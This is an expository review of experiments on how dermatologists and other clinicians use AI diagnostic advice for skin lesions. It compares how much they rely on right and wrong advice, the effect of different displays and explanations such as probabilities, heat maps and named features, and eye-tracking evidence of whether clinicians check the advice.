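Liu (2026), in *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*, reanalysed the data to measure the harm from wrong advice. Accuracy fell from 51.0% to 43.9% on cases with wrong advice and rose from 67.3% to 70.5% on cases with correct advice (the latter figures are inferred from the table). The loss per case was more than twice the gain, but correct advice was nearly four times as common.

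### Trust, confidence and experience

Küper also asked the dermatologists how much they trusted the system. Those who trusted it more accepted more of its correct advice, but also abandoned more of their own correct answers when it was wrong. Trust thus made them more likely to accept advice in general, but no better at choosing which advice to accept.

Trust had a modest effect, explaining about 6% of the variation in weight of advice. The article reports that it explained 24% of the variation in relative AI reliance and 21% in relative self-reliance, but the article's test statistics imply about 6% and 4%. The larger figures appear to be correlations misreported as shares of variance.

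Dermatologists who tended to trust technology in general trusted this system more and relied on it more. Whether they enjoyed technology, felt in control of it or liked demanding mental tasks made no significant difference.

More experienced dermatologists trusted the AI less and followed it less, but years of experience had no significant correlation with accuracy before or after the advice. Accuracy rose from 63.5% to 64.3% among those with up to five years' experience and from 64.1% to 65.2% among those with more. The results on these 24 lesions therefore don't show that the experienced group had good reason to be more cautious, although a real consultation gives dermatologists more information to apply their experience to than a single image does.

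Küper counted an answer as confident when the slider was near either end. Confident dermatologists followed the AI less and were more often right. When they were wrong, however, they were not significantly less likely to accept correct advice.

### Earlier experiments with dermatologists

Researchers have studied for about two decades how dermatologists respond when a machine disagrees with them. In *Do physicians value decision support?*, Dreiseitl and Binder (2005) had 52 volunteer dermatologists rate 25 lesion images for malignancy and decide whether to excise each lesion. The dermatologists then saw the decision-support system's rating and recommendation and could revise their own.

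Dermatologists changed their diagnosis in 24% of the cases where the system disagreed with them. Less experienced dermatologists changed slightly more often, and dermatologists who were confident in their first diagnosis changed less often. A recommendation to excise was no more persuasive than a recommendation to leave the lesion alone.

Dreiseitl and Binder concluded that physicians were "quite susceptible" to such systems and that developers must therefore validate them carefully. But a switching rate of 24% may be too high or too low, depending on how often the system was right when it disagreed with the physicians.

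Maron, Utikal and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effect on Dermatologists' Accuracy*, looked separately at right and wrong advice. They gave each of 12 dermatologists a different set of 100 dermoscopy images, half melanomas and half nevi. The dermatologists first classified all their images alone. In a later survey, they saw the same images with their earlier answers, a neural network's diagnoses and its confidence in each diagnosis.

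| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dermatologists alone | 59.4% | 70.6% | 65.0% |
| Dermatologists with AI | 74.6% | 72.4% | 73.6% |
| AI alone | 84.7% | 79.1% | 81.9% |

All 12 dermatologists became more accurate, and on average they recognised many more melanomas without raising more false alarms. The rise in specificity was too small to distinguish from chance.

The average improvement combines benefit and harm. In 27% of readings, the dermatologist was wrong and the AI was right, and the dermatologist switched to the right answer in 46% of those readings. In another 10%, the dermatologist was right and the AI was wrong, and the dermatologist switched to the wrong answer in 39% of those. The gain was about 12.4 percentage points (46% of 27) and the loss about 3.9 (39% of 10), so the net gain is roughly the 8.6 points shown in the table.

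When the AI was right and the dermatologists were initially wrong, they switched to its diagnosis 46% of the time (relative AI reliance, as in Küper's experiment). When they were initially right and the AI was wrong, they kept their own diagnosis 61% of the time (relative self-reliance). These rates sum to 107%, and a sum of 100% would mean no ability to tell right advice from wrong, so the dermatologists had only a slight ability to do so. They gained so much mainly because the AI was right in nearly three-quarters of the cases where they disagreed with it.

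The dermatologists had the AI's stated confidence to guide them, which averaged 72% when the AI was right and 35% when it was wrong. They switched to the AI's answer more often when it was confident, but they could have used this signal more. The AI's confidence averaged 63% in disagreements where they switched and 54% in those where they did not.

The dermatologists also followed the AI more readily towards melanoma than away from it. Of all their switches, 72% went from benign to malignant. This is partly because the AI diagnosed melanoma more often than they did. The averages imply that it favoured melanoma in about 61% of disagreements. But the dermatologists switched in about half of those disagreements and in only about 30% of those where the AI favoured a nevus. Dreiseitl and Binder had found no such difference. The 2020 pattern fits the later survey, in which most dermatologists said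 an AI's benign answer would not make them less likely to biopsy a suspicious lesion.

Maron and colleagues also found that the AI agreed with a dermatologist's wrong diagnosis in about 8% of readings. The dermatologists changed almost none of these diagnoses, and their average confidence in them rose from 62% to 70%. When they were right and the AI disagreed, their confidence fell from 63% to 48%.

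Experience with the tool may have helped a little. The dermatologists received their results halfway through the AI-supported images. They accepted 39% of the available corrections in the first half and 52% in the second, but the improvement in their overall performance was not statistically significant.

The 12 dermatologists also co-authored the article, knew that half of the lesions were melanomas, and had worked with the lead investigator before. Colleagues of a classifier's developers may be more willing to follow it than dermatologists recruited by mass email.

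### Average gains across studies

Krakowski, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Human-AI interaction in skin cancer diagnosis*, combined ten studies published up to November 2022 that compared clinicians with and without AI. Overall, sensitivity rose from 74.8% to 81.1% and specificity from 81.5% to 86.1%. Every group improved:

| Group | Sensitivity, alone → with AI | Specificity, alone → with AI |
|---|---|---|
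| Dermatologists | 81.8% → 86.5% | 79.2% → 87.2% |
| Residents and interns | 77.8% → 85.4% | 80.1% → 87.6% |
| Other medical professionals | 66.3% → 79.3% | 70.1% → 80.9% |

The last group, which includes general practitioners, nurse practitioners and medical students, gained most. *How is Artificial Intelligence Transforming the Skin Cancer Screening Pathway?*, a review of reviews, reports an even wider gap in gains. Generalists' sensitivity rose from 64.6% to 92.5%, while expert dermatologists' rose from 84.2% to 86.3%. But the generalists' specificity dropped by 6.3%, so they sent more healthy patients for further tests.

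Pooled averages like these show that AI advice helped on balance, but not how much harm it also did. Krakowski and colleagues note that in two of the studies, clinicians did worse when the advice was wrong. One of these studies, by Tschandl and colleagues in 2020, showed that a faulty AI could mislead even experts.

Study design may also inflate the gains. In nine of the 12 studies that Krakowski and colleagues reviewed, the same clinician judged each case first without AI and then with it, and a second look might correct a mistake even without advice. The counts from Küper and Maron suggest that the effect of a second look is small. In Küper's study, the dermatologists and the AI were both right or both wrong at first in 3,399 cases, and the dermatologists switched between right and wrong in only nine of them. Maron's dermatologists almost never changed a diagnosis that the AI shared. But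 agreement may itself discourage people from reconsidering, so ruling the effect out would take a control group that judges each case twice and sees no advice.

Newer models give more accurate advice. In *A multimodal vision foundation model for clinical dermatology*, Yan, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested one such model, PanDerm, with 41 clinicians on an online training platform. Each clinician chose among seven diagnoses for a dermoscopy image, saw PanDerm's probability for each diagnosis as a bar and a number, and chose again.

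Accuracy rose from 69% to 80% overall and from 69% to 83% for melanoma. Yan and colleagues grouped the clinicians by their scores on the platform's introductory levels, and the lowest group gained 17 points, the middle group 12 and the highest 6. Each batch of ten images contained two melanomas, three nevi and one of each other diagnosis, so rare lesions appeared much more often than they would in a clinic.

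PanDerm alone scored 81%. The clinicians' score rose to match the model's but did not exceed it, even though they could combine its answer with their own.

### Whether the pair beats the better partner

A clinician with AI can outperform the same clinician alone and still do worse than the AI. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), a meta-analysis covering many fields, found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone.

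The eight patterns show what a pair needs to do better. If clinicians rarely change an answer after the AI agrees with it, as in the experiments above, two comparisons are enough:

- The pair beats the clinician if the clinician accepts more corrections from the AI than wrong advice overturns.
- The pair beats the AI if the clinician keeps more right answers against wrong advice than the number of mistakes the clinician keeps against right advice.

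The dermatologists in Küper's study did better with the AI's advice than without it, because they corrected 139 of their mistakes and abandoned 82 right answers. They still did much worse than the AI alone, since they kept 487 right answers when the AI was wrong but 1,245 wrong answers when it was right. To outperform the AI while keeping as many of their own right answers, they would have had to accept about 65% of its corrections instead of 10%.

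A pair can more easily beat both partners when the two are equally accurate, because each is then right alone on the same number of cases. The pair then beats both whenever relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance add up to more than 100%. Suppose that in 100 cases only the clinician is right on ten and only the AI is right on another ten. With the reliance scores from Maron's experiment, the clinician would gain 4.6 right answers and lose 3.9, so the pair would beat each partner by 0.7 cases. Dermatologists with more than ten years' experience are in roughly this position, since they were about as accurate as PanDerm in the 2026 comparison of physicians and AI. They can gain from a second opinion only if they are selective about when to follow it.

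Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, found that physicians were much better at accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice in a different kind of task. In their study, 46 physicians working in dermatology answered written multiple-choice questions without images. They then saw a language model's answer with passages from guidelines and textbooks, and could revise their own. Relative AI reliance was 64.3% and relative self-reliance was 64.6%.

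The table compares the three experiments for which both scores can be calculated. The "either right" column gives the share of cases in which the clinician's first answer or the AI's was correct. This is the highest accuracy a clinician could reach by choosing between the two answers.

| Experiment | Clinician alone | AI alone | Clinician with AI | Either right | AI reliance | Self-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
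| Maron and colleagues | 65% | 82% | 74% | 92% | 46% | 61% |
| Küper | 64% | 79% | 65% | 90% | 10% | 86% |
| Chanda and colleagues | 71% | 88% | 83% | 94% | 64% | 65% |

In all three, clinicians working with the AI did better than clinicians alone but worse than the AI alone, and fell well short of what the two could have achieved together. One exception, according to Krakowski and colleagues, is the experiment by Tschandl and colleagues, in which clinicians with AI support beat both clinicians alone and AI alone.

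Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, looked at seven clinical studies outside dermatology for cases where a clinician and an AI together did better than either alone. In all seven, clinicians gave a first answer before seeing the AI's advice. The pair did better in three studies, one on spinal X-rays and two on different kinds of bowel endoscopy. In the X-ray study, which had only 288 readings, the clinicians were right 79% of the time, the AI 78% and the pair 88%. In the endoscopy studies, the pair scored between one and three points higher than the clinicians alone.

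The AI was slightly less accurate than the clinicians in those three studies, but more accurate than them in the four where clinicians using the AI did not outperform both the clinicians alone and the AI alone. Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap" and suggest that a strong AI can stop clinicians from making their own corrections.

Their counts suggest instead that clinicians accepted too little of the AI's correct advice. In the four unsuccessful studies, clinicians kept between 85% and 91% of their right answers when the AI was wrong, but accepted only 16% to 41% of its corrections. The better the AI, the more corrections a clinician has to accept to match it. These clinicians resembled Küper's dermatologists more than people who had stopped thinking for themselves.

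Yan and colleagues describe similar behaviour favourably. In another of their experiments, 37 doctors and other health workers diagnosed photographs covering 128 skin conditions and then saw PanDerm's top three suggestions. Their average score for the leading diagnosis rose from 2.83 to 3.08 out of 4, while PanDerm alone scored 3.6. Yan and colleagues attribute the gap to clinicians using the advice selectively, which preserves their autonomy. But clinicians who still scored so far below the AI after seeing its suggestions had rejected much correct advice. They may have had good reasons for their doubts, but those doubts mostly did not improve the diagnosis in these cases.

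### Why some clinicians follow and others refuse

The experiments above found too little reliance on advice, but some others find too much. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. Inexperienced radiologists gave correct ratings 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%. There is no drop nearly as large in Küper's data.

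The task accounts for some of the difference. Liu compared Küper's dermatologists with 244 people who had judged the period of paintings in an almost identical experiment, with 24 images and five wrong suggestions. The art judges, who were not experts, accepted 31% of the available corrections, three times the dermatologists' share. They kept 67% of their own right answers, compared with 85% for the dermatologists, in Liu's averages. Their accuracy on the paintings with wrong advice fell by 17 points, compared with seven for the dermatologists. The art judges who best resisted wrong advice tended to do worse when the advice was right, which suggests that many of them differed in how open they were to advice of any kind.

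The experiment by Chanda and colleagues also used written questions instead of images, so physicians could read a cited passage and check whether it supported the AI's answer. They accepted 77% of the AI's corrections when they judged that at least one citation supported its answer and 34% when they judged that none did. When the AI was wrong, physicians who had the right answer kept it in 92% of cases if they saw no supporting citation, but in only 35% if they saw at least one. This second comparison rests on 48 decisions, and the physicians' own ratings defined what counted as support, so it shows an association and cannot establish that the citations caused the change.

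Clinicians respond mainly to what they can observe of the AI's accuracy. Küper and Maron both told participants that the AI was about 80% accurate, yet participants accepted 10% of corrections in one experiment and 46% in the other. The stated figure cannot explain that difference. Maron's network was more confident when it was right, while the confidence of Küper's simulated AI was random. Dratsch's radiologists saw ten correct suggestions in a row before the errors began, which gave them reason to trust the system.

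How well a dermatologist does by relying on the AI also depends on how often the AI is wrong. A dermatologist who follows 90% of the advice that contradicts their own diagnosis will do well if the AI is usually right when the two disagree, and badly if the dermatologist is usually right. The same level of reliance can therefore look like good judgement in one experiment and automation bias in another.

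Less experienced clinicians usually follow advice more. Dreiseitl and Binder, Küper, and Dratsch all found this, and in PanDerm's test on 128 conditions, generalists changed 29% of their diagnoses while the dermatology group changed 13%. Following advice is often sensible for beginners, who make more mistakes that it could correct, but it leaves them less protected when the AI is wrong. Experts are used to trusting their own judgement, which usually serves them well but can lead them to reject correct advice about a lesion they have misread.

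Recording a first answer may also affect how clinicians respond to advice. Dratsch's radiologists made their ratings with the suggestion already in view, whereas Küper's dermatologists recorded an answer before seeing any advice and may have anchored on it. But recording a first answer does not by itself make people refuse advice. The clinicians studied by Maron and by Chanda also recorded one, and they accepted about half and two-thirds of the available corrections, respectively.

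Experiments are harder to interpret when clinicians don't give a diagnosis before seeing the AI's, because the researcher cannot tell who would have been right alone. *DermINO* (2025) tested another skin-image model and reports that clinicians' diagnoses moved closer to the model's and that they made more errors on cases where it was wrong. It attributes this to clinicians following the model. Some of those lesions may also have been hard enough for clinicians to misdiagnose without seeing its answer, and only their unaided diagnoses of the same lesions can separate the two causes. Even with that baseline, comparing Dratsch's radiologists with Küper's dermatologists would not isolate the effect of order, because the task, training and advice also differed. Isolating it requires an experiment that varies only the order.

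## Experiments on what the screen shows: probabilities, similar images and reasons

The screens also differed between these experiments. Küper's dermatologists saw a rating on a slider, Maron's saw a diagnosis with a confidence figure, and PanDerm's users saw a bar for each of seven diagnoses. The same classifier can produce any of these displays, so designers can change the screen without changing the software's accuracy. When researchers in Vienna did this in 2020, one display raised clinicians' accuracy by 13 percentage points, while two others that used the same network did not raise it.

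### How each display is made

Take the mole with the blue-grey edge again. Suppose a classifier scores it as 55% nevus, 35% melanoma, 6% benign keratosis, 2% basal cell carcinoma, 1% actinic keratosis (a scaly patch from sun damage that can turn into cancer) and 1% dermatofibroma (a harmless firm lump). Designers could show this result in six ways:

| Display | What the clinician sees | What the clinician has to do |
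|---|---|---|
| One label | "Nevus" | Accept or reject it |
| One malignancy score | 38% | Decide what level of risk calls for a biopsy |
| Probabilities for several diagnoses | Nevus 55%, melanoma 35%, and so on | Weigh the leading diagnosis against the others |
| Image retrieval | Similar past lesions with their diagnoses | Judge which similarities matter |
| Heat map | The mole with colour over part of it | Work out what in that area affected the answer |
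| Named features | "Only one pattern and only one colour", with an outline round the even part of the mole | Check the feature, and look outside the outline |

A program's single label may not be the most likely diagnosis, because developers may have set the program to answer "melanoma" at quite a low probability. *Real-world diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence in skin cancer screening* covers the first 1,230 lesions that specialist clinics saw after an AI assessment. The program had a high sensitivity for skin cancer, but its label matched the pathologist's diagnosis in only 28.6% of cases. One possible reason is that a lesion with a 95% chance of being a nevus and a 5% chance of being a melanoma could get the label "melanoma" for safety. A dermatologist who doesn't know about such a setting will assume the label is the most likely diagnosis and take it too seriously.

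A malignancy score is the sum of the scores for the cancers and their precursors, here 35 + 2 + 1 = 38%. It is useful for deciding whether to biopsy. However, it doesn't show whether most of the 38% comes from melanoma or from basal cell carcinoma, which grows much more slowly.

The full list of probabilities keeps this information and also shows that melanoma is a strong second choice. But the percentages are useful only if they are calibrated, meaning that about 35 in 100 lesions with a 35% melanoma score turn out to be melanomas. Neural networks tend to be overconfident. Developers can correct this by dividing the network's raw scores by a constant before converting them to percentages, which brings the percentages closer together.

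For image retrieval, the network turns each image into a long list of numbers. The program then compares the new lesion's list, *a*, with the list for each stored lesion, *b*:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The result is close to 1 when the two lists have nearly the same proportions. Two images may also score as similar because of something irrelevant to the diagnosis, such as the lighting. *Saliency-Enhanced Content-Based Image Retrieval for Diagnosis Support in Dermatology Consultation* describes a system that focuses the comparison on the regions that matter most for the diagnosis. This raised retrieval accuracy from 77% to 84%.

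Heat maps show which parts of an image influenced the answer. The common Grad-CAM method uses the network's last image-processing layer, which contains a set of coarse maps (A₁, A₂ and so on). Each map records where the network detected one learned pattern. Grad-CAM calculates how strongly the score for a diagnosis depends on each map, and uses the results as weights:

heat map = w₁A₁ + w₂A₂ + …, with negative values set to zero

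In a network like the one in Vienna, which takes images 224 pixels wide, these heat maps are only seven cells across, so they can pick out one side of a mole but not a single dot or streak. *Automated Skin Lesion and Cancer Detection Using Computer Vision*, a review, adds that some other kinds of heat map are noisy and can change substantially when the image changes slightly.

A heat map also leaves the clinician to guess why an area mattered. A post by one of the researchers behind *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* summarises the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's objection that people tend to assume the coloured area contains a relevant feature and the software relied on that feature alone, which is a form of confirmation bias. Image-based explanations such as heat maps are still the most common kind. *Human-centered AI as a framework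 guiding the development of image-based diagnostic tools* found 26 papers on explanations for skin-cancer software, of which 17 used images and eight used text based on concepts that dermatologists know.

Named features remove some of the guesswork because the program shows what it detected and where, but they depend on how people labelled the training images. In *When Annotation Patterns Are Learned*, Li, Bigliardi-Qi and colleagues (2026) audited a widely used set of labelled skin images. For the same disease, the odds that annotators had marked redness were about a sixth as high on dark skin as on light skin. A model trained on these labels repeated the pattern on new images. If a clinician overlooks redness on dark skin, such a model may miss it too, and its explanation will then seem to confirm the clinician's reading.

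### The Vienna comparison

Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues (2020), in *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition*, trained a network to sort pigmented lesions into seven diagnoses, of which three were malignant or could become so and four were benign. On average, it recognised 77.7% of the cases of each diagnosis.

The participants were 302 people from 41 countries, including 169 dermatologists, 77 dermatology residents and 38 general practitioners. They worked through batches of 28 images, four for each of seven diagnoses. They first diagnosed each image without support, then saw one kind of support and answered again. The network produced three kinds of support: probabilities for all seven diagnoses, a single probability of malignancy, and similar images. A fourth kind used no AI and showed how often 511 earlier human raters had chosen each diagnosis.

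| Support | Effect on accuracy | Average time to answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 5.6 seconds |
| AI probabilities for seven diagnoses | 63.6% → 77.0% | 4.6 seconds |
| AI probability of malignancy | No improvement | 5.2 seconds |
| AI image retrieval | No improvement | 16.5 seconds |
| Human votes for seven diagnoses | Improvement | 4.5 seconds |

Participants had to choose one of seven diagnoses, which favoured the two displays that listed them all. A malignancy score of 84% doesn't identify which of the three malignant diagnoses is right. The experiment therefore shows only that such a score is a poor aid for choosing among seven diagnoses. Tschandl and colleagues accept that it could still help with a yes/no decision, such as whether to biopsy.

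The image-retrieval screen didn't show which diagnosis the network rated most likely. It gave all seven diagnoses equal space, with the four closest matches for each, or 28 small images in all. Participants had to compare the lesion with each group and work out the diagnosis themselves, on a platform built mainly for phones and tablets. They took more than three times as long as they did with the probabilities. They also enlarged fewer of the similar images as the experiment went on, which suggests that they stopped finding them useful.

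A program that showed only the closest matches overall would reveal more about the likely diagnosis. If nine of the ten nearest lesions were melanomas, the clinician could count them as nine votes out of ten for melanoma. Tschandl and colleagues likewise say that another form of image retrieval might work better. Treating all seven diagnoses equally also has an advantage, because the layout is close to neutral and cannot steer the clinician towards a wrong answer by favouring it, but in this experiment it did not lead anyone to the right answer either.

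The clinicians using probabilities did about as well as the network alone. Krakowski and colleagues had counted this experiment as one in which clinicians and the network together outperformed either alone, but the clinicians' 77.0% is almost identical to the 76.9% that the network's top choice scored in a related analysis of 600 images. The combination that clearly beat the network in that analysis statistically pooled the network's probabilities with the answers of many people and reached 81.0%.

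### Who gained, and what faulty advice did

Participants with less experience gained more from the probabilities, although the relationship was weak. The least experienced group changed 26.0% of their diagnoses, and the experts changed 14.7%. Experts who were unsure of their first diagnosis gained 13.4 percentage points, while confident experts lost 0.7 points, a change too small to distinguish from zero.

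Tschandl and colleagues suggest that confident experts should ignore the AI or not use it at all. This suggestion is based on only 15 experts, and the data are compatible with anything from a loss of about seven points to a gain of about five. Following it would also leave experts without a second opinion when they are confident but wrong.

The order of the probabilities also influenced participants. When they changed their diagnosis, they nearly always switched to the AI's first choice, and they switched more often when the AI gave it a much higher probability than their own diagnosis. When they kept a different diagnosis, the AI had usually ranked it second or third. People therefore don't give equal attention to every item on a long list, but the list gives clinicians some support for resisting the top answer, which a single label cannot do.

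To test what happens when the network is wrong, the researchers altered some of its answers. If the network ranked the right diagnosis first, they rearranged the probabilities so that a random wrong diagnosis came first. They showed 155 participants a few altered answers mixed in with normal ones. The participants had a median gain of 9.5 percentage points on images with normal answers and a median loss of 6.3 points on images with altered ones. Every experience group did worse with the altered answers, including participants with more than ten years of dermoscopy.

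The errors were artificial, as in Küper's experiment. Some of the random diagnoses were probably implausible and easy to reject, but the rearranged percentages would have given them a convincing lead over the alternatives. Either way, the display that helped most when the network was right also did harm when it was wrong.

A smaller test was closer to clinical practice. Eleven physicians in Vienna reviewed stored images of 79 lesions from patients they had examined in person, without knowing that the cases were their own. With the AI's probabilities on the screen, their share of correct diagnoses rose from 55.6% to 75.0%. For benign lesions, they switched from removal to monitoring in seven of 45 decisions. But all the lesions in the sample had been surgically removed, so the physicians had far more room to recommend fewer removals than to recommend more. They also did not review the images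 a second time without AI, so some of the improvement may have come from taking another look.

Tschandl and colleagues also found a use for heat maps outside the consultation. The maps showed that the network relied more than usual on the skin around the lesion when it diagnosed actinic keratosis. They reasoned that it was detecting sun damage, which people miss when they look only at the lesion. After they taught 189 medical students this clue, the students' recognition of actinic keratosis rose from 32.5% to 47.3%. The study had no comparison group that answered twice without the lesson, and students who have just heard about a diagnosis may choose it more readily. Still, their accuracy across all seven diagnoses also rose, from 55.2% to 59.1%. The experts in this study had time to interpret the heat maps and test their interpretation, which a clinician looking at one patient's mole does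 not have.

### A system that names its reasons

Tschandl and colleagues left open whether explanations could protect clinicians from faulty advice. Chanda, Hauser and colleagues built a system that could help answer this question and tested it with 116 clinicians in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (January 2024).

The researchers began with a fixed list of ten melanoma features, such as grey patterns or black dots at the edge, and eight nevus features, such as a symmetrical combination of patterns. Fourteen dermatologists then labelled 3,611 images of melanomas and nevi by choosing the features that explained the diagnosis and outlining them on the image. They already knew each lesion's true diagnosis, which avoided misdiagnoses in the training data. It also means that the system learned how dermatologists justify a diagnosis they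 know to be right, which may differ from how they reach one.

The classifier learned to detect the features and diagnosed melanoma if it found at least two melanoma features. Its training also rewarded it for relying on the regions that the dermatologists had outlined. Its balanced accuracy was 81%, compared with 80% for an ordinary network, so requiring it to use familiar features did not make it less accurate.

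Two dermatologists who advised on the design disliked coloured heat maps because they hid the lesion, so the researchers drew a thin outline round the most influential region and named the feature in text. The wording was "strong evidence" or "some evidence", depending on how confident the classifier was.

The experiment had three phases, at least two weeks apart. Each clinician judged the same lesions in the same order each time, and half of the lesions were melanomas. In the first phase they worked alone, in the second they saw the AI's label, and in the third they saw the label with its explanation. They could answer "melanoma", "nevus (excise)" or "nevus (leave in)".

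| | Alone | AI label | AI label and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 66.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| Melanomas called melanoma | 59.6% | 63.9% | 67.9% |
| Nevi called nevus | 72.8% | 80.8% | 78.6% |
| Melanomas chosen for removal | 74.5% | 90.3% | 90.5% |
| Nevi left in place | 57.6% | 48.8% | 46.0% |
| Confidence in own diagnosis (out of 10) | 6.66 | 7.52 | 7.78 |
| Trust in the AI (out of 10) | – | 6.72 | 6.96 |
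| Agreement with the AI when it was wrong | – | 63.0% | 67.9% |

The AI's label raised accuracy by about six points. Adding the explanation raised it by another 0.9 points, too little to distinguish from chance, which the researchers wrote in a post had surprised them. The decision to remove a lesion matters more to the patient than the name the clinician gives it, and the explanation did not improve that decision. With the explanation, clinicians chose almost the same share of melanomas for removal and left slightly fewer nevi in place.

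Confidence and trust did rise significantly. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* reports increases of 12.25% in confidence and 17.52% in trust, but the averages in the table rose by only about 3.5% each. The larger figures probably come from averaging the percentage change for each image, which exaggerates increases. If one score rises from 2 to 4 and another falls from 4 to 2, the average score is unchanged, but the average percentage change is +25%.

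The clinicians' trust did not reflect how certain the AI was. They rated their trust at 6.95 out of 10 when the AI had strong evidence for at least one feature and 6.96 when it did not, even though the text stated the strength of the evidence. A warning that leaves trust unchanged is unlikely to help clinicians decide when to reject the advice.

The researchers also measured how far the AI and the clinicians gave the same reasons:

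overlap = 2 × shared features / (features the AI named + features the clinician named)

If the AI names two features, the clinician names three and they share one, the overlap is 2/5, or 0.4. The average overlap was 0.27 between the AI and a clinician, and 0.28 between two clinicians. The AI's explanations were thus about as similar to a dermatologist's as another dermatologist's would be, but dermatologists often give different reasons for the same lesion. An explanation that a clinician finds unfamiliar is therefore weak evidence that the diagnosis is wrong.

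Some of the explanations also reflected one annotator's habits. This annotator chose "melanoma simulator", meaning a nevus that resembles a melanoma, for most nevi, and the classifier learned to do the same. Many participants disagreed with this explanation, which also gave them nothing specific to check.

Clinicians who rarely used dermoscopy became less accurate when they moved from the plain label to the explanation, while those most involved in dermoscopy research became more accurate. The groups were small, but the pattern is plausible because a clinician needs to recognise a feature to judge whether the AI has identified it correctly.

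Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) reanalysed these data in *Beyond AI advice* and again found no improvement from explanations over plain advice. They found that results did improve by three points with a procedure like Kempt and Nagel's rule, in which the second clinician settles disagreements without seeing the AI's answer. With this procedure, no clinician has to judge whether the AI's advice is sound.

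### The eye-tracking study

*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up experiment, did find a gain in accuracy. In it, 76 dermatologists each diagnosed eight melanomas and eight nevi while a webcam or a dedicated device tracked their eyes. Balanced accuracy was 79.9% when the AI gave only a label and 82.7% when it also gave an explanation. Thirty-four dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same.

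The gain of 2.8 points amounts to less than half a lesion per dermatologist. It was statistically significant overall and among the 51 dermatologists who used a webcam, but not among the 25 who used the dedicated device. The researchers suggest several reasons why this experiment succeeded where the earlier one had not: the classifier was more accurate, the screen showed only the explanation the classifier was most confident in, and participants did not have to rate their trust and confidence for every image.

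The order of the phases could also explain the improvement. In a 2024 preprint of the article, Chanda and colleagues report that every dermatologist saw the plain label first and the explained version about three weeks later, with the same images in the same order. The dermatologists may have improved because they knew the task, remembered some lesions or paid more attention the second time. The researchers cite evidence that physicians remember few of the medical images they have seen, but this doesn't rule out an effect of practice. If half the dermatologists had started with explanations, the researchers could have separated the effect of the explanations from that of the order.

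There was also no unaided phase, so the study can't show how many mistakes the AI corrected or how many right diagnoses it overturned.

The eye-tracking data count fixations, the brief pauses when the eye rests on one point:

| Average fixations per image | Agreed with the AI | Disagreed with the AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI label | 14.2 | 19.6 |
| AI label and explanation | 16.7 | 22.7 |

Dermatologists looked more at the images when they disagreed with the AI, by 38% with the plain label and 36% with the explanation. The researchers read this as greater mental effort and deeper analysis of difficult cases. That may be right, but confusion would produce the same pattern. So would hard lesions, which take longer to examine and lead to more disagreement. At about 0.3 seconds per fixation, the extra looking took less than two seconds.

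The explanation added two or three fixations whether or not the dermatologist agreed with the AI. The explained screen has more on it, so the extra fixations may have come from reading the text and following the outline. It would be better evidence of checking if dermatologists looked more when the AI was wrong than when it was right. In the cases where the AI was wrong, the researchers found no significant difference between the plain and explained versions.

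The lower counts when the AI agreed with the dermatologist fit the concern about false confirmation. A dermatologist who sees a matching answer may look less carefully, although easy lesions would again lower the counts too.

### Checking an answer or being convinced by it

An explanation can give clinicians something to check, so that they accept more right advice and reject more wrong advice. It can also make the advice more persuasive, so that they accept more of it, whether right or wrong. Persuasion still raises average accuracy if the AI is usually right, so accuracy alone cannot distinguish the two effects. Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance can, because checking should raise both scores, while persuasion raises relative AI reliance and lowers relative self-reliance.

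Neither melanoma experiment reports these scores for its explanations, but each gives enough figures for a rough test. In the 2024 experiment, overall agreement with the AI rose from 77.1% to 79.5% when clinicians saw explanations. Agreement rose by 4.8 points when the AI was wrong, though this rise was not statistically significant. Given the AI's error rate of about 20%, these figures imply a rise of about two points when it was right. The explanations appear to have made clinicians more likely to agree with the AI, but no better at telling when it was right.

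The eye-tracking study looks better. The 25 dermatologists who used the dedicated device together made 400 diagnoses in each phase. With explanations, they agreed with the AI about 13 more times and made about nine more correct diagnoses. Because there were only two possible diagnoses, this means they agreed with correct advice about 11 more times and with wrong advice about two more times. We would expect this pattern if they were checking the advice, but the numbers are small and the phases were always in the same order.

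Evidence from written questions is more worrying. In the 2026 experiment by Chanda and colleagues, physicians usually gave up a right answer when a citation seemed to support a wrong one. When they disagreed with the AI and one of them was right, the AI was right in 84% of the cases where they saw support and 67% of the cases where they did not. Trusting a supported answer was therefore reasonable on average, which made such answers hard to resist when the support was false. Chanda and colleagues point out that a passage can discuss the right disease or drug without showing that the answer is correct, and that physicians did not reliably notice the difference.

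Research in other areas of medicine shows that an AI's explanations can fail to reveal its bias and can lead clinicians to reject correct advice. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites a study of 457 clinicians diagnosing acute respiratory failure, in which a biased AI with explanations lowered accuracy by 9.1 percentage points and the explanations did not help clinicians notice the bias. In one case from *A Concept-informed Interpretable Artificial Intelligence Framework for Breast Ultrasound Diagnosis* (2026), the AI correctly identified a cancer, but seven of eight readers thought its heat map marked the wrong region, and seven of the eight kept their benign diagnosis. However, MIT's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* reports a study in which clinicians resisted wrong explanations while lay people did not.

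How easily a clinician can check an explanation depends partly on the diagnosis. If the AI diagnoses melanoma and outlines a grey pattern, the clinician can check whether that spot is grey. A nevus diagnosis depends mostly on the absence of melanoma features, which an outline can't mark. For the mole with the blue-grey edge, the screen might correctly outline an even pigment network in the middle. The clinician would find the network and feel reassured, while the evidence of melanoma lay outside the outline. This kind of explanation is therefore least useful against the most dangerous error, a missed melanoma.

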